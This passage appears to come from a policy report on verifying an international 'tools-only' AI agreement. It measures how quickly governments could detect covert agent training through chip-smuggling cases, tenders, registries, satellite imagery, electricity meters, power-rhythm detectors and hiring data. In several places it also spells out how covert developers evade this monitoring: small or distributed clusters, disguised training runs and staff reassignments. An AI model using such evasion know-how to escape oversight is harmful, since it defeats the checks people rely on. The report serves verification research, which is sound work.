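A similar mismatch appears in the case against the owner of EarthMade Computer, whom the Justice Department accuses of sending servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Shipping companies do not usually buy servers, but EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in the first ten months of 2024, according to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026).

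Customs officers can see the export paperwork when goods leave, but the exporter writes it. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes Operation Gatekeeper, in which a Texas businessman admitted to a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips under false descriptions. The scheme ran from October 2024 to May 2025 and involved more than 7,000 chips, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, a single developer with all of these chips could have completed a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three weeks. In February 2025, investigators from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, seized one shipment with incorrect paperwork in Atlanta.

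After chips are exported, middlemen hold the useful records. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026), submitted to a congressional committee, identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro. A Supermicro co-founder and two other men allegedly told the company what to order and had the servers sent on to China, including about $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. At the prices in the EarthMade and Gatekeeper cases, and assuming eight chips per server, that would be roughly 14,000 to 22,000 chips in three weeks.

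Supermicro's auditors visited the warehouse in August 2025, about three months later, and Commerce Department inspectors visited after them. Prosecutors allege that the men had stocked the warehouse with non-working replicas for both visits because the real servers had already left. An inspection that only counts servers can therefore add to the lag if a passed check persuades investigators to look elsewhere.

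The last record comes when the final user installs the chips. A public university or army unit may have published a tender and a contract, but a private company normally publishes neither. If the company rents chips instead of buying them, the only record is its contract with the cloud provider.

### Lags in six diversion cases

The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes the remaining case. A Florida company that called itself a realtor allegedly exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement agents stopped its third and fourth exports.

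| Case | First order or shipment | First known investigative step | Public charge | Months from first order or shipment to public charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | Search of the office, days before the arrests | August 2025 | 34 |
| EarthMade | 2023 | No date given | October 2026 | 33–45 |
| Thai orders (nothing shipped) | October 2023 | Suppliers' own checks, January–February 2024 | March 2026 | 29 |
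| Supermicro servers | 2024 | Commerce Department inspection, after the August 2025 audit | March 2026 | 15–26 |
| Florida realtor | October 2024 | No date given; agents stopped the third export | November 2025 | 13 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | October 2024 | Seizure in February 2025 | December 2025 | 14 |

The median time to a public charge is roughly two years. The table omits undiscovered schemes, so the true median is probably longer.

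Investigators can learn of a scheme long before the public does. Gatekeeper is the only case in the table with a firm date for an early government step, the Atlanta seizure, which came about four months after the first shipments and ten months before the announcement. But one mislabelled shipment doesn't establish who is behind it or how large the scheme is, and the exports or attempted exports went on until May. Investigators certainly had a confirmed finding by October 2025, when the businessman pleaded guilty, so the detection lag was between 4 and 12 months. This is the best estimate available for a large hidden chip purchase, but it comes from one case.

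Suppose a developer with an empty site orders its chips in month 6 and the government needs three months to respond. Both figures are assumptions. If the program lasts 15 to 36 months and the government takes 4 to 12 months to learn of the order, the warning margin ranges from 15 − 6 − 12 − 3 = −6 months to 36 − 6 − 4 − 3 = 23 months. For anyone who has to wait two years for public charges, such as a foreign government without its own intelligence sources, the margin ranges from −18 to 3 months.

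Criminal cases are slow partly because prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused knew the chips were going to China, not just that the chips got there. Evidence of this tends to be in private messages, which investigators may get only when they seize a phone, as they did at ALX. Keeping a case secret also helps investigators reach other members of a network. The Gatekeeper plea remained sealed for two months, during which agents arrested two more men.

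CyberScoop cites Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, who says BIS suffers from "chronic underresourcing" and that a single shipment of these chips can cost more than its annual enforcement budget. Alperovitch recommends greater use of civil penalties, which require less evidence and a lower standard of proof. An agency enforcing a tools-only rule could go further and inspect companies on well-founded suspicion alone. It would then avoid most of the delay between the seizure and the plea, but it would also inspect more innocent companies.

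These cases identify smugglers, but an agent program would be run by the smugglers' customers. None of the five press releases from August 2025 to March 2026 names a final user in China. In the Supermicro case, the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), from 8 December, adds a defendant and alleges that the group diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, and its customers. Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls this the government's most definitive allegation against Megaspeed so far. It came almost nine months after the first charges, and Megaspeed's customers are a step further along the supply chain.

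### Restricted chips in Chinese tenders

Public tenders name the user, so they allow chips to be traced from the buyer's end of the supply chain. One of the clearest examples is C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, published in July 2026. C4ADS, a Washington research organisation that works from public records, searched Chinese procurement contracts dated between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026 for American-designed chips that need a licence. It then looked up the buyers and sellers in company registers. Universities and research institutes in at least six cities had bought at least 56 such chips for about $1.7 million. Many of the chips were listed as single lines in large orders for mixed equipment, and the sellers were often regional dealers that Nvidia had not authorised.

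The oldest of these contracts was about a year old when C4ADS published, and the newest about six months. Other signs took as long or longer to surface. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* relays a Reuters finding that the Harbin Institute of Technology bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025. The purchase came to light eight months later, in March 2026. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) draws on a February 2026 study of the Chinese military's published requests for AI systems. The study covered documents from January 2023 to December 2024, which were 14 to 37 months old when it came out.

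Almost all of this is recognition delay, because anyone could have read the documents when they appeared. Some were tenders without a winner, such as a Shanghai Maritime University request for two A800 chips and ten gaming cards, so a prompt reader could have known about the purchase before it happened. The main obstacle is the number of documents. C4ADS went through more than 100,000 for an earlier investigation with the *New York Times*. An agency that searched new tenders by computer every day could presumably find a chip that is named openly within days, though nobody has published a test of this.

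Some buyers name the chips openly. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 for the business intelligence firm WireScreen. Many notices named Nvidia products and appeared on official military procurement sites. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips* reports about 500 attempts by military units to get the chips. A second analysis by WireScreen (2026) found that one research institute bought advanced AI hardware 54 times in seven months. Costello also found American chips inside servers that the paperwork described as domestic, which a search for product names would miss.

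These buyers risked little by publishing their purchases, because it was illegal for the seller to export the chips but legal for the buyers to own them. A developer breaking a tools-only rule in its own country would have strong reason to avoid a public tender. The six-to-twelve-month lag therefore roughly shows how long open records go unread, but is a poor guide to how long hidden purchases would take to surface.

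Customs data also cover private buyers. C4ADS (2026) used them to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The report came out in September 2026, between eight months and three and a half years after the shipments. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or half a percent of the sales in the Supermicro case. C4ADS counts only chips named in the documents, and says that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

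A restricted chip in China is also weaker evidence than it used to be. In July 2026 the head of BIS confirmed that Chinese firms had bought some H200s with official approval, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). An analyst who finds an H200 in a contract now has to rule out a lawful sale first. The same would be true of nearly every chip under a tools-only rule.

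### How many chips have a known owner

Analysts can compare the total number of chips manufactured with the number they can account for, instead of following single purchases. Epoch AI has done this for the leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use its figures, which put the world total at 20.2 million chips.

| Group | Chips (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to a named owner | 15.7 | 78% |
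| Attributed to China, owner not identified | 1.12 | 6% |
| Smaller known companies and unknown owners | 3.36 | 17% |

Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure, which is their judgement rather than a count, as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is generous because it assumes that one developer holds every missing chip. A cluster of that size could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks.

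A chip's owner may be known even when its location is not. Epoch has identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. The recorded owner may also be wrong. In the Supermicro case, the servers belonged on paper to a company in Southeast Asia long after they had allegedly gone to China. A count of owners based on sales figures could therefore include diverted chips in the 78 percent.

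Even a very accurate count would be of little use for finding a small program. DeepSWE's developers trained their agent on 64 chips. If Epoch could trace 99.9 percent of the total, 20,200 chips would still be untraced, enough to supply more than 300 such teams.

### Registries, location checks and customer checks

The lags above arise under export controls, where investigators start from a suspicion and work backwards. A chip registry would record every chip at the factory and each later transfer, so investigators would learn of a missing chip without needing a prior suspicion. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include financial intelligence and only two include efforts to detect illegal chip trading.

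A chip registry is feasible because so few companies make the parts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and ASML alone makes the lithography machines the factories need. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly for this reason and partly because developers may learn to spread a training run over many small sites. Chips already sold are the weak point, because a new registry would depend on owners to declare them, and owners would leave out the chips that matter most.

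With a registry, the detection lag for a diverted chip depends mainly on how often someone checks that it is where it should be. Yearly visits would give an average delay of six months, and the Supermicro case is a warning about how much a visit can miss. Remote location checks could be far more frequent. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which servers around the world send messages to a chip and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within *t* milliseconds is at most

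d = 300 × t ÷ 2 kilometres

from the server. (The division by two accounts for the return journey.) A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay an answer but cannot speed it up, so a distant chip cannot appear to be close.

The chip signs its replies with a secret key, which a replica in a warehouse lacks. But if someone extracts the key, another device at the expected location can answer for the chip. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem, and say that existing chips would probably need an added processor or better security.

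Alperovitch supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would introduce location checks for exported American chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced it by April 2026. He describes the bill as an investigative aid that would give exporters, and possibly BIS, data on where chips end up. It would not switch any chips off. Daily checks could cut the time to discover a smuggled chip from months to days, but this is an assumption, since no such system exists at scale yet. Location checks would not detect a developer that uses its chips at their declared address.

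Rented computing needs a different remedy. A cloud provider knows from the first day how many chips a customer is using and for how long, but a government usually learns this only by asking. Costello found that Chinese military buyers increasingly turned to companies that rent out computing. Alperovitch proposes "know your customer" rules, like those for banks, which would require providers to verify their clients' identities. His example is a plan by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to use advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a cloud company. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include such checks.

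Customer checks could greatly shorten the lag when a foreign company rents tens of thousands of chips, since the provider could report the contract before work begins. They are much less effective for a small customer with a real business, because the provider can confirm the customer's name and address without knowing whether the rented chips are training a translation tool or an agent.

### Programs without a suspicious purchase

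A chip purchase gives no warning if a declared laboratory made it before the covert program began. A company's quarterly chip orders also give no warning if the company secretly assigns a few hundred of the chips to an agent.

Small programs can also rent chips. DeepSWE's final training run used 9,216 chip-hours, which would cost about $28,000 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. INTELLECT-3 used 512 chips for two months, which would cost a little over $2 million at the same price. A cloud company has many customers who spend that much on ordinary work.

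Even when a small program buys chips illegally, investigators may be too late. The 400 A100s that the Florida group allegedly exported before investigators intervened are equivalent to about 126 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, and could have repeated DeepSWE's training run in three days. For a developer that already has a base model, the program duration is one to six months. If the developer ordered and received its chips on the first day, a four-month detection lag and a three-month response would still give a margin between −6 and −1 months.

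Purchases of training environments can point to agents specifically. Reinforcement learning requires practice tasks and simulated environments, such as copies of websites or office software, and some companies build these to order. A large order for environments in which a model must take hundreds of steps is hard to explain if the buyer is making only tools, and the seller can see this from the specification before training starts. If sellers had to report such orders, authorities could get an earlier and more specific warning than from any record of chips. No one seems to have measured how long these orders take to reach the authorities, and for now a covert developer could avoid them by using free training tasks such as those for DeepSWE and INTELLECT-3.

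## Construction and electricity use

A developer that has obtained chips must house, power and cool them. Outsiders can see this work at a large site more than a year before the chips run, but a small site may be detectable only from its electricity meter readings.

### From permit to first use

In the United States, a developer normally needs an air quality permit for the diesel generators that back up a data centre. The application often contains blueprints, an address and the owner's name, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. But not every local government puts these documents online, and many planned projects stall. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by SynMax, a company that sells construction forecasts, counts nearly 600 projects announced for 2026, of which only about 200 now look likely to open that year.

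Satellites can track construction once it starts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the visible stages in order: cleared land, the outline of the data hall, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling equipment and substations, and commissioning. Epoch AI uses images, permits and company statements to date these stages, and GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports Epoch AI's range for the time from construction to operation.

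| Visible stage | Time until first use of the chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Permit application | no reliable figure | practice differs between places |
| Start of construction | just over 1 year to 3.6 years | Epoch AI's data, reported by GlobeSt |
| Foundations | about 20 months | Epoch AI's forecast for one building |
| Finished roof | about 5 months | Epoch AI's default assumption |
| Nearly complete building | about 6 weeks | Epoch AI's estimate for one building |

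The five months after the roof is finished come from Epoch AI's assumption that fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network take 150 days. Epoch AI sets a later opening date if no cooling or power equipment has appeared by then. The figures for foundations and for a nearly complete building come from a single campus. Epoch AI saw one building there almost finished on 15 May 2026 and estimated it would be in use by 30 June. It expected the next building, on land workers had already cleared, to open in January 2028.

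Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks the largest AI sites, which now go from empty land to operation in under two years, so the earlier assumption of 12 to 24 months for construction seems reasonable. SynMax monitored 138 American projects through weekly satellite images and found that the median build in 2025 took five months less than SynMax's older benchmarks. At one Meta site, the first structures stood eight weeks after land clearing because Meta put its chips in large industrial tents while it built the permanent halls.

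The best-known fast build is Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI reportedly finished it in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The company used a former Electrolux factory, so it didn't have to clear land or build a roof, the stages that satellites show best. A covert developer that converted an existing building as quickly would complete the program in about 7–16 months, compared with 15–36 months on an empty site.

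### When outsiders noticed

Satellites pass often enough to keep the delay in collecting images short. Epoch AI can get low-resolution images about every three days, weather permitting, so the average delay is a day and a half. SynMax checks 886 known campuses every week, according to its *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting*.

Recognizing a data centre in satellite images takes much longer. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres wide, which show cleared land and large roofs but not what they are for. Analysts need pixels of about 50 centimetres to identify equipment and 30 centimetres to count the fans on a cooling unit. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so covering the contiguous United States once, about 8 million square kilometres, would cost at least $120 million at list prices. Analysts outside governments therefore buy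 detailed images of places they already suspect. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

Epoch usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases, and then looks for it in satellite images. After the *New York Times* alerted it to Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched images of the county and quickly recognised the buildings, which resembled an Amazon site the analysts knew in Indiana. They found some other sites by luck. While looking for part of a Meta campus in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

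Epoch AI's map of AI data centers started in November 2025 with 13 of the largest American sites. *AI data centers near you*, an AIAIAI.FYI page that republishes the data, listed 96 sites a year later, 76 of them running. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the map covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The older count that Koopmanschap and Barten used covered far less, at 15 percent of chips. Still, by Epoch AI's estimate, about half of the capacity was missing from the map after a year of work, even though the owners of the mapped buildings had mostly made no effort to hide them.

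Two sites have dates precise enough to estimate a lag. The first is a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from 3 May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units. The builder, Khazna, announced the project on 15 October, five and a half months later. An analyst looking at the May image could not have told the site from any other building project, and a covert developer would make no announcement. The images became useful once people knew what the site was. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from the same month shows unfinished foundations.

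The second, Colossus, started up in August 2024, so if the 122 days ended then, work began in April or at the start of May. By 9 July, 10 to 14 weeks after work began and three to eight weeks before the start-up, the local utility had published a map of the substations that would supply it. The 10 to 14 weeks are an upper limit on the recognition lag, since people in Memphis may well have known sooner, but xAI was not hiding the project.

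Even at a well-known site, equipment in plain view can go uncounted until someone decides to check. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs arranged by environmental campaigners showed 35 at the end of March 2025. xAI began to remove the extra turbines after public complaints.

Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories by their combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Builders usually install these around the time the roof is finished or later. An analyst with only images may therefore be unable to recognise a secret data centre until about five months before its first use.

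Evidence confirmed after the roof is finished can still come early enough. A developer that starts with an empty site needs another 3 to 12 months after the chips start up, for pretraining, post-training and deployment. Going from the finished roof to a working agent takes about 8 to 17 months in total. If the government needs three months to respond, the warning margin is positive as long as analysts confirm their finding within 5 to 14 months of the roof's completion. If the rules require developers to declare large data centres, analysts would only have to confirm that an undeclared one exists. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from other kinds, but they think infrared images could show whether a building is in use, because constant computing and cooling may keep its temperature steady all day.

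### The 10-megawatt limit

A classifier that Joshua Clymer released in 2025 seems to be the only published test of how small a data centre can be before satellites miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre in its sample with a power capacity above 10 MW and missed all four below that level, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four misses are too few to establish a threshold, and the sample had no site between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that their threshold is based on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. A perfect hit rate also does not measure false alarms. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of them (an invented figure) would leave analysts with 59,000 buildings to check.

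Cooling needs support a limit of roughly this size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, yet its computers fit into 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with several of them looks unusual. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A 0.1 MW site, with about 100 chips, fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

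Some large data centres also have no obvious cooling fans outside. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard building is one example, and it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. Amazon wasn't trying to hide anything, but a classifier that relies on cooling equipment could miss such a building even if it drew well over 10 MW.

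All of this assumes the owner does not try to hide. If the owner does, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. Post-training needs much less hardware. INTELLECT-3's 512 chips would draw roughly 0.8 MW with cooling and DeepSWE's 64 about 0.1 MW, so satellites would probably detect neither.

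Large sites also need large power connections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the transmission lines to plants with similar demand, such as aluminium smelters, are visible to satellites, and suggests sending inspectors to smelters in case someone has secretly refitted one. A utility often knows of a new connection before there is anything to photograph. In July 2024, the utility's map of xAI's Colossus site already marked a "future" 150 MW substation, which was supplying most of the site's grid power by May 2025. But xAI had been running the chips there since August 2024, so the date of a grid connection is a poor guide to when training can begin.

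### Small sites with their own meter

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall calculates the load of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft agreement would leave unregistered. Each chip accounts for about 1 kilowatt (kW) in practice, including its share of the server. Cooling adds about 60 percent, which brings the total to

16 × 1 kW × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW

A hidden cluster in a house would use as much electricity as about 20 average American households, which use 1.2 kW each. Parshall therefore rules out houses and looks at businesses.

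A load of 26 kW is ordinary for a business. About 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kW, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect power monitoring to fail at this scale. Parshall proposes also checking how steady the load is, using the load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak. A business that closes at night has a load factor of around 0.5, while chips that train day and night have one close to 1.

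Few buildings use electricity that steadily. Among 796 measured buildings that average at least 50 kW, six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a model of the whole American building stock, about 8 out of 492,000 did. If the measured share applied nationally, inspectors would have about 3,700 buildings to visit, which a national agency could manage. If the model is right, they would have only about 8. The true number could be higher than either figure, because the measured buildings are a convenience sample with hardly any factories, and many factories run day and night.

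Utilities have found loads smaller than Parshall's cluster. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, a seventh of the cluster's load, in a search for cannabis growers. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. BC Hydro, the provincial utility, looked for the theft by comparing the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount billed to customers. Together with new customer meters, this helped cut the theft by more than 80 percent. A 2010 regulation required the system, but the software for the complete comparison was not due until late 2016. The method also finds only electricity that nobody pays for, so it would miss a careful AI developer, who would pay the bill.

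About 85 percent of American commercial meters report every hour or every 15 minutes, so most of the records needed for a load-factor check already exist. But a monthly load factor requires a month of data, and analysts would want several months of data before sending an inspector. Repeating DeepSWE's training on 16 chips would take 24 days, less than one billing month.

### Small sites inside a larger customer

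A developer can also place chips in a factory or office building that already uses a lot of power. Parshall assumes that utility data would expose the chips if they made up 20 percent or more of the building's load. To hide 26 kW, a building therefore has to average about 130 kW or more. He estimates that the United States has roughly 235,000 such sites. Utility data can't show which of them contains the chips, so someone has to visit the sites to find out.

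Fewer sites can conceal a larger cluster. A cluster of 2,048 chips draws 3.3 MW, and fewer than a thousand American sites are big enough to conceal it. About 20,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two years, draw 32 MW. Only about fifty industrial sites could absorb that load, and a facility of that size should be visible to satellites anyway. A program that spreads its chips over many small sites is harder for inspectors to detect.

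Suppose that a run uses *S* sites among *N* possible hosts. If inspectors visit *k* hosts at random and always find the chips when they visit the right one, the chance that they miss every site is about (1 − k/N)^S. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

k = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/S))

Parshall estimates that two years is the longest training run worth starting under a treaty. Finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time takes 131 sites of 16 chips each. With *N* = 235,000, *k* is about 5,300 visits over the two years, or about 2,650 a year. For comparison, OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

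Several assumptions keep the number low. If a visit finds hidden chips only half the time, inspectors need about 5,300 visits a year. If they don't know how large the clusters are and must cover every size, they need about 6,750. The 20 percent rule is also optimistic. Parshall tested a very simple screen that flags customers whose monthly use rises by 20 percent and stays up for six months. It missed 17 to 26 percent of the clusters it should have caught, and allowing for those misses would roughly double the visits. He expects more advanced screens to do better but has not measured one. The analysis also leaves out sites that generate their own power.

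Even with several of these problems at once, the total would probably stay below OSHA's. The inspectors would also have an even chance of finding their first site within about five and a half months, long before the run ends. The chance that they have found nothing after a fraction *x* of the two years is about 0.05^x, which falls to one half at x = 0.23.

A faster program barely changes the number of visits inspectors must make each year. For a fixed amount of computation, finishing in half the time takes twice as many sites. When *S* is large, *k* is close to 3N/S, so doubling the sites halves the visits needed, but inspectors also have half the time to make them. The table applies the formula to shorter runs, assuming that extra sites do not make training less efficient. The 4.5-month figure is Parshall's window at present rates of progress.

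| Run | Duration | 16-chip sites | Visits during the run | Visits per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 months | 131 | 5,300 | 2,650 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12 months | 262 | 2,670 | 2,670 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.5 months | 699 | 1,000 | 2,680 |
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training) | 91 days | 1 | 223,000 | 900,000 |

In the last row, a developer with a base model may need only one site. To have a 95 percent chance of finding that site, inspectors would have to visit 95 percent of the 235,000 hosts within about three months, at thirty times OSHA's rate. Even if idle chips stretched the run to a year, inspectors would need to make the same number of visits. At 2,650 visits a year, the rate at which they would almost certainly find the large run, they would have about a 0.3 percent chance of finding this one before it finished.

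### Telling training from other work

Declared data centres are expected to use a lot of electricity, so inspectors there need to know what the chips are doing. In large training runs, all the chips calculate at the same time, then exchange results, and repeat this cycle roughly once a second. They draw about 30 percent less power during the exchange. Chips that serve customers have no common rhythm, because requests begin and end at different times. The detector that Kimpson, Baker and Graham describe in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* relies on this difference.

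The detector cuts five minutes of power readings into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds. In each piece, it measures how far every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second stands out from the rest. A real training rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the detector looks for the best continuous path from one piece to the next. The score of a path is

V = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of pieces

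where one step is 0.0625 cycles per second. Random noise can produce a strong frequency in one piece, but rarely a chain of neighbouring ones.

The detector recognised at least 96 percent of five-minute windows with undisguised training when its threshold was set so that 1 percent of windows without the main training run raised a false alarm. The detection rate of a simpler test, which looks for one fixed frequency, fell from 98 to 23 percent when the rhythm drifted moderately. The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, it caught only a third of the windows. Ordinary utility meters are far too slow, so inspectors would have to install their own.

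A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a false alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about three false alarms daily at every site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. For each one they calculate *p*, the share of training-free windows that score at least as high, and convert it into

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

They multiply these values together as the day goes on and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A suspicious window with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and an unremarkable one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. A few suspicious windows therefore don't trigger an alarm if most others look normal.

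The best disguise tested went undetected in 73 percent of the single windows. The combined test caught 44 percent of the disguised runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. Most of the remaining runs would have stayed hidden however long the test continued. However, in an experiment with a very small language model, disguised training needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. Whether the increase is as large for frontier models is unknown.

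These results come from simulated power data. The simulated training follows published measurements, but nobody has checked the simulated customer traffic against a real data centre. Other equipment with a regular cycle can cause false alarms. Batteries can also smooth the load before it reaches the meter, in which case inspectors would need a second meter closer to the chips. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment on real hardware in which a probe on a chip's power cables separated training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, but such a probe requires access to the chips.

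The detector may also be tuned to the wrong frequencies. Parshall examined three real training jobs, on 8 or 16 chips, that repeated their cycle every 10 to 16 seconds, which is too slow for the detector's range. His own, slower method could detect such jobs at a building's meter but often missed them further up the grid.

Reinforcement learning differs even more from the training in the simulations. Most of INTELLECT-3's machines were generating attempts at tasks, which is the same kind of work as answering customers. Each training step took about 25 minutes, so a five-minute window would cover only a fifth of a step. The power use of the machines that updated the model may have followed a faster cycle, but a meter would record it mixed with the irregular load of the others. The electricity use of a laboratory training an agent this way could look much like that of one serving a chatbot,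 and no published test seems to have tried to tell the two apart.

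## Hiring records and research publications

A power meter can show that chips are busy, but not what they are being used for. Job advertisements and research papers often state the purpose openly, but the developer writes both and can leave out anything that would reveal a covert program.

### From a job advertisement to a workforce dataset

A new employee leaves traces in a predictable order. The employer advertises the job and makes an offer, and the employee starts work. Some time later, the employee updates their profile on a site such as LinkedIn. Finally, a workforce data company copies the profile and adds the new job to the dataset it sells.

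Employers advertise a job before the work starts because they still need someone to do it. Revelio Labs, a data company, gathers data from sources including company career pages and job sites, and offers some data weekly or even daily, according to its *FAQs*. An agency could therefore see a new advertisement within days, although the job offer that follows is private.

A profile change comes after the work has begun, often long after. The delay occurs because people are slow to update their profiles and data companies copy each profile only from time to time, according to Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025).

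Careers advice is the best available guide to the first delay, between starting a job and updating a profile. Drexel University's *Update your LinkedIn profile* recommends making the change within the first 90 days of a new job, and its author knows plenty of people who had not done so after six months. The second delay, between the update and its appearance in a dataset, is better documented. In *Time Travel on Professional Profiles*, Bloom, Moore and colleagues (2026) used Revelio's records of changes to American LinkedIn profiles from August 2020 to January 2026. The median gap between the last copy of the old profile and the first copy of the new one was 58 days. A change made at a random moment in a gap of that length waits an average of 29 days to be copied. For about one update in ten, the gap was longer than four months.

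Revelio normally delivers each month's data on the 15th of the following month, which adds another 15 to 45 days.

| Step | Timing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | 2–4 months before the first working day | assumed |
| Updated profile | 0–6 months after the first working day | borrowed from careers advice |
| Copy by the data company | about 1 month after the update | calculated from measured gaps |
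| Delivery to clients | about 1 month after the copy | the company's delivery schedule |

A new employee therefore appears in the dataset roughly two to eight months after starting work. A developer that already has a base model needs only one to six months to finish an agent. If its new staff start on the first day and the government needs three months to respond, the margin is at most 6 − 0 − 2 − 3 = 1 month, before allowing any time for recognition and confirmation. For a developer with an empty site, whose specialists might start in month 6, the margin before those two delays ranges from 15 − 6 − 8 − 3 = −2 months to 36 − 6 − 2 − 3 = 25 months.

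A job advertisement avoids most of this delay, but a developer has to place one only if it needs new people. An advertisement is also weak evidence of an agent, because under a tools-only rule a company building permitted tools would want many of the same engineers, and a sensible developer would not advertise for staff to build a prohibited system.

### People missing from the data

Revelio Labs has profiles for about 65 percent of the American workforce. Its employment statistics leave out military personnel, freelancers, the self-employed and anyone at a company with fewer than five visible profiles. A covert program in a military unit or a tiny new company might never appear in them. Revelio corrects for late updates by predicting how many hires will appear later, based on how many did in the past. This improves the estimate for a whole industry, but it can't show that a particular engineer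 has joined a particular project.

Staff reassignments leave an even larger gap in hiring records. A declared laboratory can move twenty engineers from a permitted product to a prohibited agent in an afternoon. It doesn't need to advertise, and the engineers can leave their profiles unchanged because they still have the same employer. Even if some of them changed their job titles, Revelio's hiring figures would not change, because Revelio does not count job changes within a firm. The laboratory might later advertise to fill their old jobs, but those advertisements would describe the permitted work.

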